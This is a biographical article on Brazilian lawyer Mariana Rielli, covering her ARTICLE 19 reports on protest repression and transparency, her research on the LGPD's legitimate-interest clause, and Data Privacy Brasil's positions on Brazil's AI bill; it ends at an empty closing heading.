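# Mariana Rielli: Brazilian Lawyer and Former Co-Director of Data Privacy Brasil

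## Education and career from 2014 to 2026

Mariana Rielli is a Brazilian lawyer who works on data protection, digital rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence. She sits on the Members' Council of Data Privacy Brasil, an organisation that teaches, does research and campaigns on those subjects, and she was its co-executive director from July 2023 to July 2026. Earlier she worked at the Brazilian office of ARTICLE 19, an international organisation for freedom of expression, where she helped document the policing of protests and the secrecy of public bodies. She has co-written almost all her published work, since 2019 most often with Bruno Bioni and Rafael Zanatta, the legal scholars with whom she directed Data Privacy Brasil.

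Rielli has a law degree from the University of São Paulo (USP). According to Data Privacy Brasil, she also trained in social project management and public policy at SENAC-SP, the São Paulo arm of a national vocational training service, and has worked for non-profit organisations since 2014. The SENAC training fits the posts on her record, which are in research, advocacy and project management rather than legal practice.

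### ARTICLE 19

At ARTICLE 19, Rielli was a research and advocacy adviser in the Legal Reference Center, a team of four or five people that included Camila Marques, her most frequent co-author in those years. *Monitoramento da Lei de Acesso à Informação Pública em 2014*, which UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, dates in its archive to 14 May 2015, lists Rielli among the team's staff. *Os 5 anos da Lei de Acesso à Informação* (Paes, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2017), a review of the first five years of Brazil's freedom of information law, still lists her there.

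Most of the ARTICLE 19 reports that credit her are about protest. In June 2013 huge demonstrations filled the centres of Brazil's big cities, and police responded with rubber bullets, tear gas and arbitrary arrests. ARTICLE 19 has monitored protests since that year. *As ruas sob ataque* ("The streets under attack") covers 740 protests in the states of São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro between January 2014 and June 2015. Marques, Lima, Rielli and four others wrote the report in 2015, although the online file dates from 2017.

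The seven counted at least 849 detentions. On 22 February 2014 alone, police in the city of São Paulo detained 262 people and used kettling for the first time, drawing a cordon around dozens of demonstrators without regard to whether anyone inside it had broken the law. The seven argue that repression had not eased since 2013 and had become more deliberate. In May 2014, for example, the São Paulo military police replaced the names on one special unit's badges with codes of the type "SD 1155308m1". Hardly anyone could memorise such a code in a scuffle, and it is hard to pursue a complaint against an officer nobody can identify. The totals are limited by the choice of states, though. The team chose these two partly because the national press and human rights groups watch them most closely, so it was more likely to learn of incidents there.

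*Nas ruas, nas leis, nos tribunais* ("In the streets, in the laws, in the courts") (Marques, Moribe and colleagues, 2017) continued the monitoring and recorded 1,244 detentions of demonstrators between August 2015 and December 2016. Rielli was again one of seven authors.

Her other subject was access to public information. Brazil's Access to Information Law, in force since May 2012, lets anyone request documents from any branch of the state, including the courts. In May 2016, *Caminhos da transparência* ("Paths of transparency"), by Paes, Marques, Rielli and three others, tested whether the courts complied. The team sent three requests to each of the 27 state courts, asking about its budget for applying the law, the requests it had refused and why, and the documents it had classified or declassified. Of the 81 requests, 46 (56.8 per cent) got no reply, and 29.6 per cent got a full answer.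 Only one court published its list of classified documents. The sample was small, but the results are poor given that the questions concerned the courts' own duties under the law.

The same six objected to a rule of the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, that required anyone requesting information to supply two identity numbers. They wrote that one document would be more than enough, and that identification was such a delicate matter because personal data was poorly handled. The objection is a minor point in a long report, but it is an early mention of data protection in work that Rielli signed.

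*Repressão às escuras* ("Repression in the dark") (Maia, Marques and colleagues, 2017), which Rielli wrote with three co-authors, drew on information requests that ARTICLE 19 had sent to security departments, ministries and the telecommunications regulator between February and June 2016. ARTICLE 19 asked about the rules on force at protests, whether Rio's security department had bought any software for the 2016 Olympics, and the criteria the armed forces would use for jamming telecommunications signals. Rielli and her co-authors concluded that secrecy and repression reinforce each other, since people who cannot see the rules for police conduct cannot demand that officers follow them. Early in 2016, for example, the São Paulo state government had declared 26 subjects concerning its military police secret for up to 15 years, including operating manuals.

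Rielli's last ARTICLE 19 report, *5 Anos de Junho de 2013*, looked back over the whole period. It followed an infographic of the same title that she and Marques had coordinated and written for the fifth anniversary of the protests (Marques and Rielli, 2018). In the report, Rielli, Teixeira and Marques (2019) counted more than 70 bills in Congress that would restrict protest, up from about 15 in 2013. Bills are only proposals, so the count is better evidence of legislators' mood than of the state of the law. One bill did pass, the Anti-Terrorism Law of March 2016, which exempts social movements. Legislators then introduced 17 more bills to change it, and Rielli and her co-authors warned that these would turn the law against the groups the exemption protects.

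The report's passages on surveillance are the closest to her later career. Rielli and her colleagues write that federal, state and municipal bodies began working together to monitor crowds as the 2014 World Cup approached. Police systematically filmed protests and used the images in investigations. Investigators also searched social networks and in some cases broke the secrecy of private communications. The report came out in April 2019 or later, after Rielli had left the ARTICLE 19 staff.

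ARTICLE 19 took a position on data protection while Rielli worked there. In *Proteção de dados pessoais no Brasil*, Banisar, Guillemin and Blanco (2016) compared the three data protection bills then before Congress. They called for an independent regulator with its own budget and a law that would also bind the police and armed forces. They also wanted the law to refer explicitly to the Access to Information Law, so that officials could not cite privacy to withhold information such as public servants' salaries. Rielli is not credited in the analysis, so it is evidence of the debate around her, not of her own view of the bills at the time.

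She also worked as a research consultant for the Alianza por la Libre Expresión e Información, a Latin American network of free-expression organisations. Her Tech Policy Press contributor biography, *Mariana Rielli*, lists this post between those at ARTICLE 19 and Data Privacy Brasil, without dates.

### The data protection law and its regulator

Rielli joined Data Privacy Brasil in March 2019, when Brazil had passed a data protection law that was not yet in force. Recording Law's *Brazil Data Privacy Laws* (2026) dates the General Data Protection Law, or LGPD (Law 13,709), to 14 August 2018 and its entry into force to 18 September 2020. The law covers companies and public bodies, including foreign firms that offer goods or services to people in Brazil. It brought together rules on personal data from some 40 laws. Its central requirement is that organisations have a legal ground for using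 personal data. Consent is the familiar ground, and another is legitimate interest, which allows use without consent under certain conditions. Individuals can ask what data an organisation holds about them and require it to correct mistakes.

The ANPD, Brazil's national data protection authority, is responsible for enforcement. Official documents of 2026 call it an agency. A board of directors runs it, issues rules and can penalise offenders. Daiane Conde, a privacy professional who contributed to França and Martins's *Entrelinhas* (2024), notes that when the ANPD sets a penalty, it considers the offender's good faith and whether the offender had working internal procedures to limit harm. Data Privacy Brasil's *Recondução ao CNPD 2024-2026* (2024) describes the National Data Protection Council, which exists alongside the board, as an advisory body of 23 members. Bioni holds one of its civil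 society seats.

The Brazilian government's *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* gave the country's data protection regulator, the ANPD, a new structure. The regulator's board also approved a plan to bring its rules into line with Law 15,352 of 25 February (ANPD, 2026). In *ANPD's 2026 reorganization*, Furtado and Nascimento, two lawyers who advise companies, read the reorganisation as the end of the agency's formative years and expect deeper enforcement.

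### Data Privacy Brasil

The organisation began in 2018 as a training school, and a research association grew out of it in 2020, about a year after Rielli arrived. The school probably grew partly because a new law was about to bind nearly every company and public office in the country, and their staff had to learn it. Data Privacy Brasil says it has trained more than 6,000 professionals, and its clients include the ANPD, government institutions and the justice system.

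In his preface to *Entrelinhas*, Zanatta recalls a remark made at an internal seminar in 2021 by Danilo Doneda, who wrote a classic Brazilian book on data protection. Doneda thought the group's strength was keeping a university spirit inside a private organisation. Zanatta takes this to mean a Brazilian university's three traditional tasks of teaching, research and "extension" (work with the community outside the university).

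The arrangement also brings the organisation close to the regulator. It trains ANPD staff, one of its founders sits on the ANPD's advisory council, and its researchers publish proposals on what the ANPD should do. These ties give its research a practical grounding that a university department might lack, but they are also a reason to read its judgments of the ANPD with the relationship in mind. Data Privacy Brasil has a conflict-of-interest policy for employees with outside projects, and it has donations above 200,000 reais independently evaluated.

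Data Privacy Brasil now dates the integration of its school and its civil association to 2026. In January 2024, however, França and Martins already described it as an organisation born of the union of the two, without giving a year. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Association*, a staff page from 2025, instead describes it as born of a "partnership" between them. Some job titles on that page still name only the school, some only the association, and some both. Most likely, the two shared a name and leadership for some years before they formally merged.

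Rielli's first large task at Data Privacy Brasil was to lead the Privacy and Data Protection Observatory, a research project on the LGPD. She then became project coordinator, later institutional development coordinator, and in July 2023 co-executive director.

Her two fellow directors had backgrounds in academic law. Bioni, a co-founder, has a doctorate in commercial law from USP and has been a study visitor at the European Data Protection Board and the Council of Europe. He has written one book on the function and limits of consent and another on accountability in data protection. The OECD's *Digital Ministerial* lists him as a member of the commission of jurists the Brazilian Senate set up to draft an AI bill.

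Zanatta specialises in collective data protection, which covers groups as well as individuals, and published a book on it in 2023. *Rafael Zanatta*, a profile by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists a doctorate from USP, with a period of study in Amsterdam, and a master's degree in law and economics from Turin. He had previously been a researcher at the consumer organisation Idec and at InternetLab. Rielli, by contrast, came through advocacy and project management.

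The 2025 staff page lists Bioni as a director of both the school and the research association, and Zanatta and Rielli as directors of the association only. Publications of the period nevertheless name all three as the organisation's directors. *Política Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (2026), Data Privacy Brasil's June 2026 proposal for a national data protection policy, is one of the last to do so. Such a credit records who was in charge and does not prove that Rielli wrote the text or that it sets out her personal opinion.

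While she was a director, Rielli studied for a master's degree in philosophy at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, focusing on data and digital societies. She was still working on it in 2025 and has since completed it.

Her term as co-executive director ended in July 2026, according to Data Privacy Brasil, which gives no reason. Two new members joined the Advisory Board that month, and the school and association merged the same year. Rielli and Bioni have both moved from the directorship to the Members' Council, which Bioni chairs, and Zanatta is now the only executive director. The council's other members are Graciela Selaimen, a journalist who was a programme director at the Ford Foundation until 2021, and Rodolfo Avelino, an information security specialist who is also on the board of ARTICLE 19 in Brazil.

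## Research on Brazil's data protection law

Rielli wrote about the history and interpretation of the LGPD but did not help draft it, since Congress had passed the law before she joined Data Privacy Brasil. The ANPD did not start work until November 2020, and in early 2021 organisations still had no Brazilian case law or official guidance on legitimate interest, one of the law's vaguest clauses. In 2019 Rielli was the sole author of an article in the lawyers' journal *Revista do Advogado* about how the law acquired its list of legal grounds. She did most of her later research on the law with others.

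### The interviews and the multisector account

Data Privacy Brasil's *Memória da LGPD* ("Memory of the LGPD") is a series of 18 video interviews about the ten years of debate before the law passed. It was produced by the Observatory that Rielli led, and covers how the debate progressed and what delayed it. The series page lists no interviewers or editors, so the only evidence that she worked on the series is her leadership of the Observatory. The page doesn't name the interviewees either, but later works that quote the series identify Bioni and Beatriz Barbosa, a coordinator of the media campaign group Intervozes. Danilo Doneda, who took part in the first public consultation on the law, was probably another.

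Bioni and Rielli also wrote a 34-page history of the law, "A construção multissetorial da LGPD: história e aprendizados" ("The multisector construction of the LGPD: history and lessons"). It is the first chapter of *Proteção de dados* (2022), a collection Bioni edited. "Multisector", a common word in Brazilian internet policy, describes a process in which government, companies, academics and campaign groups all take part.

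*O processo de construção da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD)* (Araújo, 2022), a bachelor's monograph at the University of Brasília, uses the interview series to recount how the law was made. The Ministry of Justice first consulted the public in 2010 and 2011, with little result. A later draft reached the Chamber of Deputies on 12 May 2016, the day the Senate opened impeachment proceedings against President Dilma Rousseff. A special committee held 11 public hearings and two international seminars. In 2018 its rapporteur, Orlando Silva, brought companies, academics and campaigners together to go through the bill point by point. After four meetings they had a text that everyone could accept, though no one fully liked it. The Chamber passed it unanimously on 29 May 2018, and more than 80 organisations backed a manifesto in its favour while it was in the Senate.

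In a talk summarised by NIC.br, which runs Brazil's internet domain registry, Bioni said the consultations had cleared up many disagreements early, so consensus came faster once Congress took over.

Talking plausibly helped produce the agreement, but Araújo also points to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the EU's new data protection regulation and the government's wish to join the OECD. There was also some bargaining, as the president of the Chamber wanted to reform the credit register and some participants insisted on the data protection law first. The agreement was not unanimous. The government and many companies preferred a rival Senate bill. After the vote in the Chamber, some companies lobbied the Senate for changes, and business groups later asked President Michel Temer to veto the creation of the ANPD, which he did when he signed the law.

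Araújo still calls the process an example of democracy at work. He added three interviews of his own, with a campaigner, an academic and a representative of the judiciary, but none with a company. The campaigner called the law "the possible agreement" and regretted that his side had failed to stop services from requiring personal data as a condition of use. People who spent years working on a law have reasons to remember it as a shared achievement, and a student who relies on interviews with them can easily adopt that view.

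*Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD)*, a doctoral thesis by Francisco (2024) at the State University of Londrina, draws instead on rapporteurs' speeches and press reports. These sources are less affected by hindsight, although rapporteurs also like to present their bills as consensual. The multisector account also appears in lecture slides by Schneider (2024), which cite the Observatory's website for the law's long, winding and participatory history.

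### How legitimate interest entered the law

Bioni, Rielli and Marina Kitayama, a researcher at Data Privacy Brasil, followed the legitimate interest clause through this process. Bioni's 2022 collection has two chapters by them, one on the dispute over the clause during drafting and one on putting it into practice. In the preface, the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva writes that the book gathers articles published over the years. The two chapters are probably among these, since their titles match the first two parts of an earlier paper, Bioni, Rielli and Kitayama (2021), in *Legitimate Interests under the Brazilian General Data Protection Law*.

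The ministry's 2010 draft made consent the rule and listed all other grounds for processing data as exceptions. The first consultation drew 794 contributions, and only Nokia proposed anything like the later clause on legitimate interest. Legitimate interest first appeared in July 2015, when Senator Aloysio Nunes rewrote a Senate bill to list it alongside consent as an equal ground.

A second consultation, under way at the time, drew more than 1,800 contributions. Telecoms companies and the banking federation Febraban supported the new ground, partly because they thought people were tired of consent requests. Two research bodies, GPoPAI at the University of São Paulo and ITS Rio, wanted a balancing test attached because they feared that companies would otherwise treat the ground as a "blank check". The ministry's 2016 bill therefore included a separate article setting conditions, which became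 Article 10 of the LGPD.

The conditions were nearly removed again in the Chamber. Silva dropped the references to anonymisation and security, and the dispute over the remaining conditions continued until just before he filed his text. Barbosa says in her interview that negotiations had failed, and that half an hour before the deadline she warned Silva that campaigners would attack his report. When he asked what she wanted, she says, she wrote it on a sheet of notepaper, which he gave to an adviser.

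Bioni remembers the dispute differently. In his interview, he said that companies wanted legitimate interest, campaign groups did not, and academics found wording that both could accept. The 2021 paper also concludes that academics did most of the brokering, but it cites a 2016 study by the research centre InternetLab, which found that no organisation in the consultation had rejected legitimate interest outright. Bioni seems to remember the two sides as further apart than they were. He witnessed the events, co-wrote this history of them and was associated with GPoPAI, one of the groups it presents favourably, which published his study of the data protection bills in 2016.

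The written record partly supports the academics, because the 2016 bill contains conditions that GPoPAI and ITS Rio had asked for. Barbosa's account, which is about pressure rather than consensus, is the better guide to the last days in the Chamber, though she too is describing her own success. The interviews are most useful for details like the notepad, which no official document would have recorded.

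ARTICLE 19, where Rielli worked in those years, sent a speaker to a 2017 hearing on the clause. The paper does not name the speaker or suggest that Rielli helped write the clause.

### The test an organisation must pass

Article 7 of the LGPD lists ten legal grounds for processing personal data and ranks none above the others. Legitimate interest, one of these grounds, can belong to the organisation that controls the data or to a third party. For example, a bank that shares card data with other banks to stop fraud serves their interests as well as its own. An organisation that relies on this ground has more to justify than it would under the others, because it decides for itself whether its interest is legitimate.

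Suppose a shop wants to use its purchase records to advertise to existing customers. Under the conditions that Bioni and colleagues derive from the law, it would have to:

1. **Name a lawful interest and a concrete purpose.** The interest is the general benefit, here more sales. The purpose is the particular use, such as emailing people who bought running shoes about a new model. Keeping the records in case they prove useful one day does not count.
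2. **Use only the data it needs.** The shop needs an email address and the type of product. It probably does not need the customer's full purchase history.
3. **Weigh its interest against the customer's rights and legitimate expectations.** A rough check is whether the customer would feel betrayed. Few people would mind an email about shoes from a shop where they buy shoes. They might well mind if the shop combined its records with data bought from other companies.
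4. **Add safeguards.** The shop should tell customers what it is doing and, as good practice, let them opt out.
5. **Record its reasoning.** The law prescribes no form for this, but the shop has to be able to show how it reached its decision.

The simple email would probably pass, but a detailed profile built from several sources would be much less likely to pass the second and third steps.

The paper has 26 fictional cases of its own in ten fields, including keyloggers on employees' computers, email marketing and the automated evaluation of students. Each field gets a "thermometer" that shows which stages of the test need the most care. The three do not rule on whether each use is lawful, which is sensible because the answer depends on details that a short case leaves out.

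Several steps of the test depend on contested readings of Article 10. The article sets conditions for the legitimate interests of "the controller" but does not mention third parties. Bioni, Rielli and Kitayama argue that the conditions must also cover third parties, because the law gives no reason for third parties to have lighter duties.

Article 10 also has two items, one about promoting the organisation's activities and one about protecting the individual, including their legitimate expectations. The three argue that an organisation must satisfy both, noting that "and", not "or", joins them. This grammatical point is weak, because the article introduces the items as examples. They argue better from purpose, saying that an organisation would have nothing to balance if promoting its own business were enough.

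The three are more tentative about the right to object, which the LGPD grants only where an organisation has failed to comply with the law. They suggest, as a possible interpretation, that frustrating someone's legitimate expectations could count as such a failure, though this stretches the text. Without this reading, people could withdraw consent whenever they liked but would have little say over data used under legitimate interest. The three also think that relying on legitimate interest should not automatically trigger an impact assessment, since the risk comes from what an organisation does with the data rather than the legal ground it picks.

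Rielli defended some of these readings herself at a webinar in January 2021, which *8 temas chave de implementação* (Bioni, Rielli and colleagues, 2022) summarises. It is one of the few places where her own view is separate from her co-authors'. Mário Viola, a researcher at the European University Institute, argued that Article 10 deliberately names only the controller, because the controller has to assess the interest no matter who holds it. Rielli replied that the same conditions should apply no matter who makes the assessment. Viola also thought that people's expectations might be impossible to gauge when an organisation has no direct relationship with them, as in humanitarian work. Rielli accepted that expectations could weigh less in such cases, but not that they could be ignored. In her view, the two items of Article 10 are weighed against each other.

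Google paid for the research on legitimate interest, and Google and Facebook funded the Observatory as a whole. Both companies make their money from advertising and have a stake in a legal ground for processing data that does not require consent. The paper discloses the funding. It gives legitimate interest the same standing as consent, which suits the funders, but rejects the looser readings of Article 10.

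Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF and Data Privacy Brasil Webinar* reports that Miriam Wimmer of Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, and a board member of the Belgian data protection authority spoke at an event about the English edition. The ANPD has since published its own guide to legitimate interest. According to Legalmondo's legal blog post *Brazil*, the guide sets out a three-step test that starts from a specific, concrete and legitimate purpose. The 2021 paper also starts there, but Article 10 and European practice both support that starting point, so the similarity doesn't prove that the paper influenced the guide.

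### "LGPD em movimento"

The January 2021 webinar was one of eight in the series "LGPD em movimento" ("The LGPD in motion"), which Data Privacy Brasil held between September 2020 and May 2021 with funding from Meta, Facebook's parent company. The themes were:

- international data transfers
- children and adolescents
- contracts as a legal ground
- automated decisions
- individuals' rights
- legitimate interest
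- civil liability
- impact assessments

Bioni and Rielli edited the resulting collection, and Rielli co-wrote seven of its eight essays. The editors copied the multisector format of the debates on the law, drawing panellists from companies, universities, campaign groups and public bodies. Each essay summarises a discussion, and most add later developments and further reading. The method is good for finding where people disagree, but it cannot show how common each view is, since the organisers chose the panellists.

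The panel split, for instance, over whether legitimate interest could justify processing children's data. Isabella Henriques of Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation, thought it conflicted with the child's best interests and would lead to constant violations. The law professor Chiara de Teffé would have allowed it in exceptional, well-justified cases. Bioni, Iasmine Favaro and Rielli left the question to the ANPD.

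Bioni and Pedro Martins's essay on automated decisions deals with the right to have a decision reviewed if a machine alone made it. Juliana Sakai of the watchdog Transparência Brasil had been surveying the federal government's use of algorithms, and every agency said its tools only supported staff and did not make decisions. If "alone" is taken literally, hardly anyone could use the right. Enrico Roberto of InternetLab therefore proposed that a decision should still count as made by a machine alone if a human just signs off on it.

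In the essay on transfers, Bioni, Favaro and Rielli argued that a strong and independent ANPD would help Brazil gain recognition abroad for adequate data protection, which would spare companies expensive alternatives. The EU assessed Brazil's framework in a 2026 decision.

The essay on civil liability, which Rielli wrote with Bioni, Júlia Mendonça and Thaís Aguiar, bears most directly on the story of a multisector consensus. Although the sectors had agreed on the law's text, the panel could not agree on whether it requires an organisation to be at fault before it owes compensation for harm. Flávia Lefèvre of Intervozes, who had taken part in the debates on the law, recalled that the sectors had fought over every word, and believed that liability without fault had prevailed. Crisleine Yamaji of Febraban answered that the phrase "regardless of fault" had been removed from the bill during those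 debates. Daniel Dias, a law professor at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, thought that the bargaining had left a garbled chapter, probably with no single principle that could make sense of all its articles.

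## Positions on Brazil's AI bill

Bill 2338/2023, the AI bill, would be Brazil's first general law on artificial intelligence. It addresses some problems that the LGPD left open, such as when a person can have a machine's decision reviewed. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) wrote *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* in December 2024, in the few days between a Senate committee's approval of the bill and the full Senate's vote. They explain what the bill would do, list what negotiators had cut from it and urge both houses of Congress to pass it. They write on behalf of Data Privacy Brasil, so the positions are also the organisation's, and the text does not distinguish her views from his.

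### The bill's path through Congress

A commission of jurists worked for a year on the text that Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in 2023. Zanatta and Rielli were judging a text that their fellow director Bioni had helped write as a member of the commission, and they state openly that Data Privacy Brasil took part in the drafting through him.

A temporary Senate committee debated the bill throughout 2024, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. The bill received almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The committee approved Gomes's version on 5 December and the full Senate passed it on 10 December. The Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the bill's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

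The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) names Luísa Canziani as its chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, and Data Privacy Brasil (2025) published a report that organises what the outside participants said.

Progress then slowed. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report and the two houses still had to talk (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado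 Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

The AI bill was still stuck in the Chamber of Deputies in late November. In the newspaper column *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, Leitão (2026) blames deputies aligned with the big technology companies, which he thinks want to delay the vote as long as possible and then remove the bill's substance. The same deputies had been holding up a bill on competition in digital markets, but the Chamber passed that one less than two weeks later, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. The AI bill was still awaiting a vote in early December 2026. If the Chamber changes the text, the bill goes back to the Senate.

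### Why principles were not enough

In 2021 and 2022, much of the private sector wanted a law that stated principles without setting rules according to risk. The bill lists 20 foundations for AI in Brazil and 17 principles for its development and use. Zanatta and Rielli argue that a federal law without specific rules for the riskiest uses would be ineffective. They mostly assert this without demonstrating it, but the reasoning is easy to illustrate. A principle of non-discrimination requires an employer to avoid discriminatory results, but it doesn't specify who must check the hiring software, when, or what a rejected candidate can ask for.

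The bill imposes heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. It bans some uses, including autonomous weapons, software that predicts from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime, and abusive scoring of citizens by public authorities. High-risk uses are legal but carry extra duties. These uses include university admissions, decisions on welfare benefits, many medical diagnoses and border control.

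Rights also depend on risk. Anyone affected by any AI system has a right to know that they are dealing with one, to privacy and to protection from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system can also demand an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it. A company's duty to check its system before anyone is harmed protects people who would never notice the harm themselves. If the check fails, people can use their own rights without waiting for a regulator to act.

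The bill lets the authorities add to its list of high-risk uses, based on how likely and severe the harm is, because a fixed list would soon go out of date. Zanatta and Rielli say it is crucial to keep this power. They report pressure to loosen the article that contains it, possibly with the federal government's support.

Zanatta and Rielli focus on such everyday uses of AI. They cover "systemic risk", which the bill defines as serious harm to fundamental rights from general-purpose or generative systems, but do not discuss a loss of human control over advanced AI.

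### An automated hiring system

Suppose a chain of shops buys software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for sales jobs. Before using it, the chain may carry out a preliminary assessment, in which it briefly evaluates the system's risk level itself. This software is clearly high-risk, because the bill lists recruitment and candidate screening as high-risk uses, along with promotion, dismissal and performance evaluation.

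A high-risk system needs an algorithmic impact assessment before it goes into use. The software company and the chain share this duty according to their roles. They can choose their method but must at least examine the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures that would reduce harm, and whether those measures work. The chain can ask the software company for information it needs, subject to trade secrecy.

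A company's hiring software might learn from past decisions to mark down people with gaps in their employment. This criterion looks neutral, but it would count against many women who had stopped work to raise children. The bill's definition of indirect discrimination covers such a case if the criterion is unlawful or abusive. A competent assessment should find the pattern, and the company could then remove the criterion. The public could read the assessment's conclusions, except for any trade secrets.

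If the assessment misses the problem, a rejected applicant still has the right to an explanation, which must be free, in simple language and given within a reasonable time. Once she learns that the gap counted against her, she can contest the result, perhaps by pointing out that she was on maternity leave. She can also ask for a person to review it, though she has no right to the job itself.

These rights apply to a system's recommendations and predictions as well as its decisions. The LGPD's right of review covers only decisions that a machine made alone. The AI bill would probably still protect the applicant if a shop manager simply picked from the software's top ten.

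Zanatta and Rielli point out two limits on the explanation. The first is trade and industrial secrecy. The software company could probably refuse to reveal its exact formula, but it would have a weaker case for hiding that employment gaps lower a score. The second is the state of the art in technology. If nobody can reliably tell why a complex model ranked one CV below another, the applicant may get only an approximate explanation. The companies must still take "effective and proportional measures", and a regulator would have to decide what that means. Regulators would also set the deadlines and procedures for explanations, so much of what the applicant could expect depends on rules that do not yet exist.

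### The regulators

The bill would leave enforcement to the SIA, a network of regulators. In the Senate's version, the ANPD coordinates the network, and existing regulators keep authority over their own fields, such as Anatel in telecommunications, Anvisa in health and the Central Bank in finance. A permanent council called CRIA would help the regulators cooperate and would produce guidelines. CECIA, a committee of scientists and other specialists, would provide technical guidance.

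The ANPD would also set procedures for impact assessments, represent Brazil in international AI bodies and make rules for activities without their own regulator. It would probably regulate the shop chain's hiring software for that reason, while Anvisa would largely regulate a system for diagnosing patients.

Senators abandoned a plan for one central authority in mid-2024. Businesses in many industries preferred their existing regulators and feared that a new agency would have too much power. In a May paper, ANPD (2024) supported the mixed system and proposed itself as the most suitable body to lead it. Zanatta and Rielli also want a coordinator with real powers to intervene. Their organisation has ties to the ANPD, so they are not impartial about who should coordinate.

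The government has since proposed a different arrangement in its own bill, PL 6237/2025, which reached the Chamber on 8 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* (2025). CGI.br, the committee that steers Brazil's internet policy, explains that the government tabled this bill to avoid a constitutional flaw. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose certain changes to the federal executive, and the earlier AI bill came from a senator. In the text from the Presidência da República (2025), the top body of the SIA is a new council of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD. Ministers could then outnumber the regulator five to one on the body that supervises AI policy, which would give the government of the day much more influence than the Senate's version does.

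Even without ministers, it is hard to say where the ANPD's authority would end and a sectoral regulator's begin. A November 2025 legal opinion in Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) addresses this question, including whether the ANPD can be a "residual" regulator, filling the gaps others leave, and also set guidelines the others must follow.

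### What the Senate cut

Zanatta and Rielli's main regrets concern workers, information and facial recognition. On 28 November 2024 Gomes published a version that, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), removed several protections for workers, including the provisions on mass layoffs and the right of workers to take part in impact assessments. The shop chain could therefore leave its sales staff out of the assessment of software that scores them. The bill instead calls for regulators and the Ministry of Labour to draw up guidelines on matters such as job losses, safety, training and collective bargaining.

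A week later, in the name of freedom of expression, Gomes removed risks to information integrity and the democratic process from the criteria the authorities could use to add high-risk uses to the list. The bill uses "information integrity" for the result of an environment in which people can get reliable, diverse and accurate information. Gomes also added an article that leaves the regulation of online content to separate laws where it may affect free expression.

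His worry was reasonable, because a regulator who can impose duties on a system for its effect on political debate has some power over that debate. But the Senate committee also deleted a requirement that developers of generative AI identify and reduce foreseeable risks before putting a product on sale. That requirement covered fundamental rights and the environment as well as information, so removing it went well beyond what a concern for free speech required.

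The bill bans real-time remote facial recognition in public places, with four exceptions. The police could use it to investigate serious crimes, with a judge's permission. They could also use it to find victims or missing people, to respond to a crime in progress that carries more than two years in prison, and to recapture fugitives or carry out arrest warrants. Data Privacy Brasil had opposed the technology throughout 2024. The exception for arrest warrants is especially broad, since a camera cannot pick one wanted person out of a crowd without scanning everyone else's face. Some senators wanted to give the police more freedom. One amendment, described in a Senado Federal report, would have exempted public bodies from the bill's governance rules wherever the rules hindered public security or investigations.

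Zanatta and Rielli still supported the bill. The last round of negotiations had left the rights chapter unchanged and kept the risk levels, the impact assessment and the power to add high-risk uses. The bill had also gained rules on copyright, which they counted among civil society's main victories. Developers would have to publish a summary of the protected works they used and pay for them, and authors could in some cases refuse to let their works be used. The committee's vote was unanimous. Zanatta and Rielli called passage "a necessary step" and feared that powerful companies would use any further delay to weaken the text.

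They argue that Brazil would have had none of these duties without the bill, and that rejecting an imperfect text would not have restored the lost protections. Two years later the duties still do not exist, so the compromise has so far removed the workers' provisions without giving anyone the benefits.

### The submission of September 2025

In December 2024, Zanatta and Rielli asked the Chamber to pass the bill without setbacks. Nine months later, however, their organisation asked for many changes intended to strengthen it. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) is a collective work by its researchers. It lists Rielli as one of three directors but does not credit her individually with any proposal. The document was written for the deputies' advisers, and for each clause it gives the reason for the change, the current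 wording and a replacement.

One proposal would add a right to object to the use of personal data to build AI datasets and train AI systems. Companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta had begun training AI on their users' data by default. According to the submission, they relied on legitimate interest, changed their terms of use and made it practically impossible for users to refuse. In its guide to legitimate interest, the ANPD had described the right to object as essential, but the organisation thought the regulator's efforts had not been enough against several companies acting in the same way.

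At least for AI training, the new right would make up for the LGPD's narrow right to object, which Bioni, Rielli and Kitayama had tried to broaden in 2021. It would also remove an oddity in the Senate's text, which lets a songwriter object to the use of her songs but gives no similar right to someone whose personal data a company uses.

The proposed clause is a single line, though, and has no exception for scientific research, unlike the bill's copyright rules. It also doesn't specify what a company must do about a model it has already trained on the data, and removing one person's contribution from such a model may be very difficult. The right would work best if people could use it before training starts, so companies would have to warn them in time.

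The bill often refers to "vulnerable groups" but defines only vulnerability, so the submission also proposes a definition that includes children, older people and people with disabilities. The bill exempts AI made solely for national defence. Data Privacy Brasil would keep that exemption but require the armed forces to respect due process and the law's principles, as the LGPD already does for personal data. The submission also calls for better tools against AI-generated disinformation, including mandatory labels and audits, which would restore some of what the bill lost in the Senate.

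### Industry's objections

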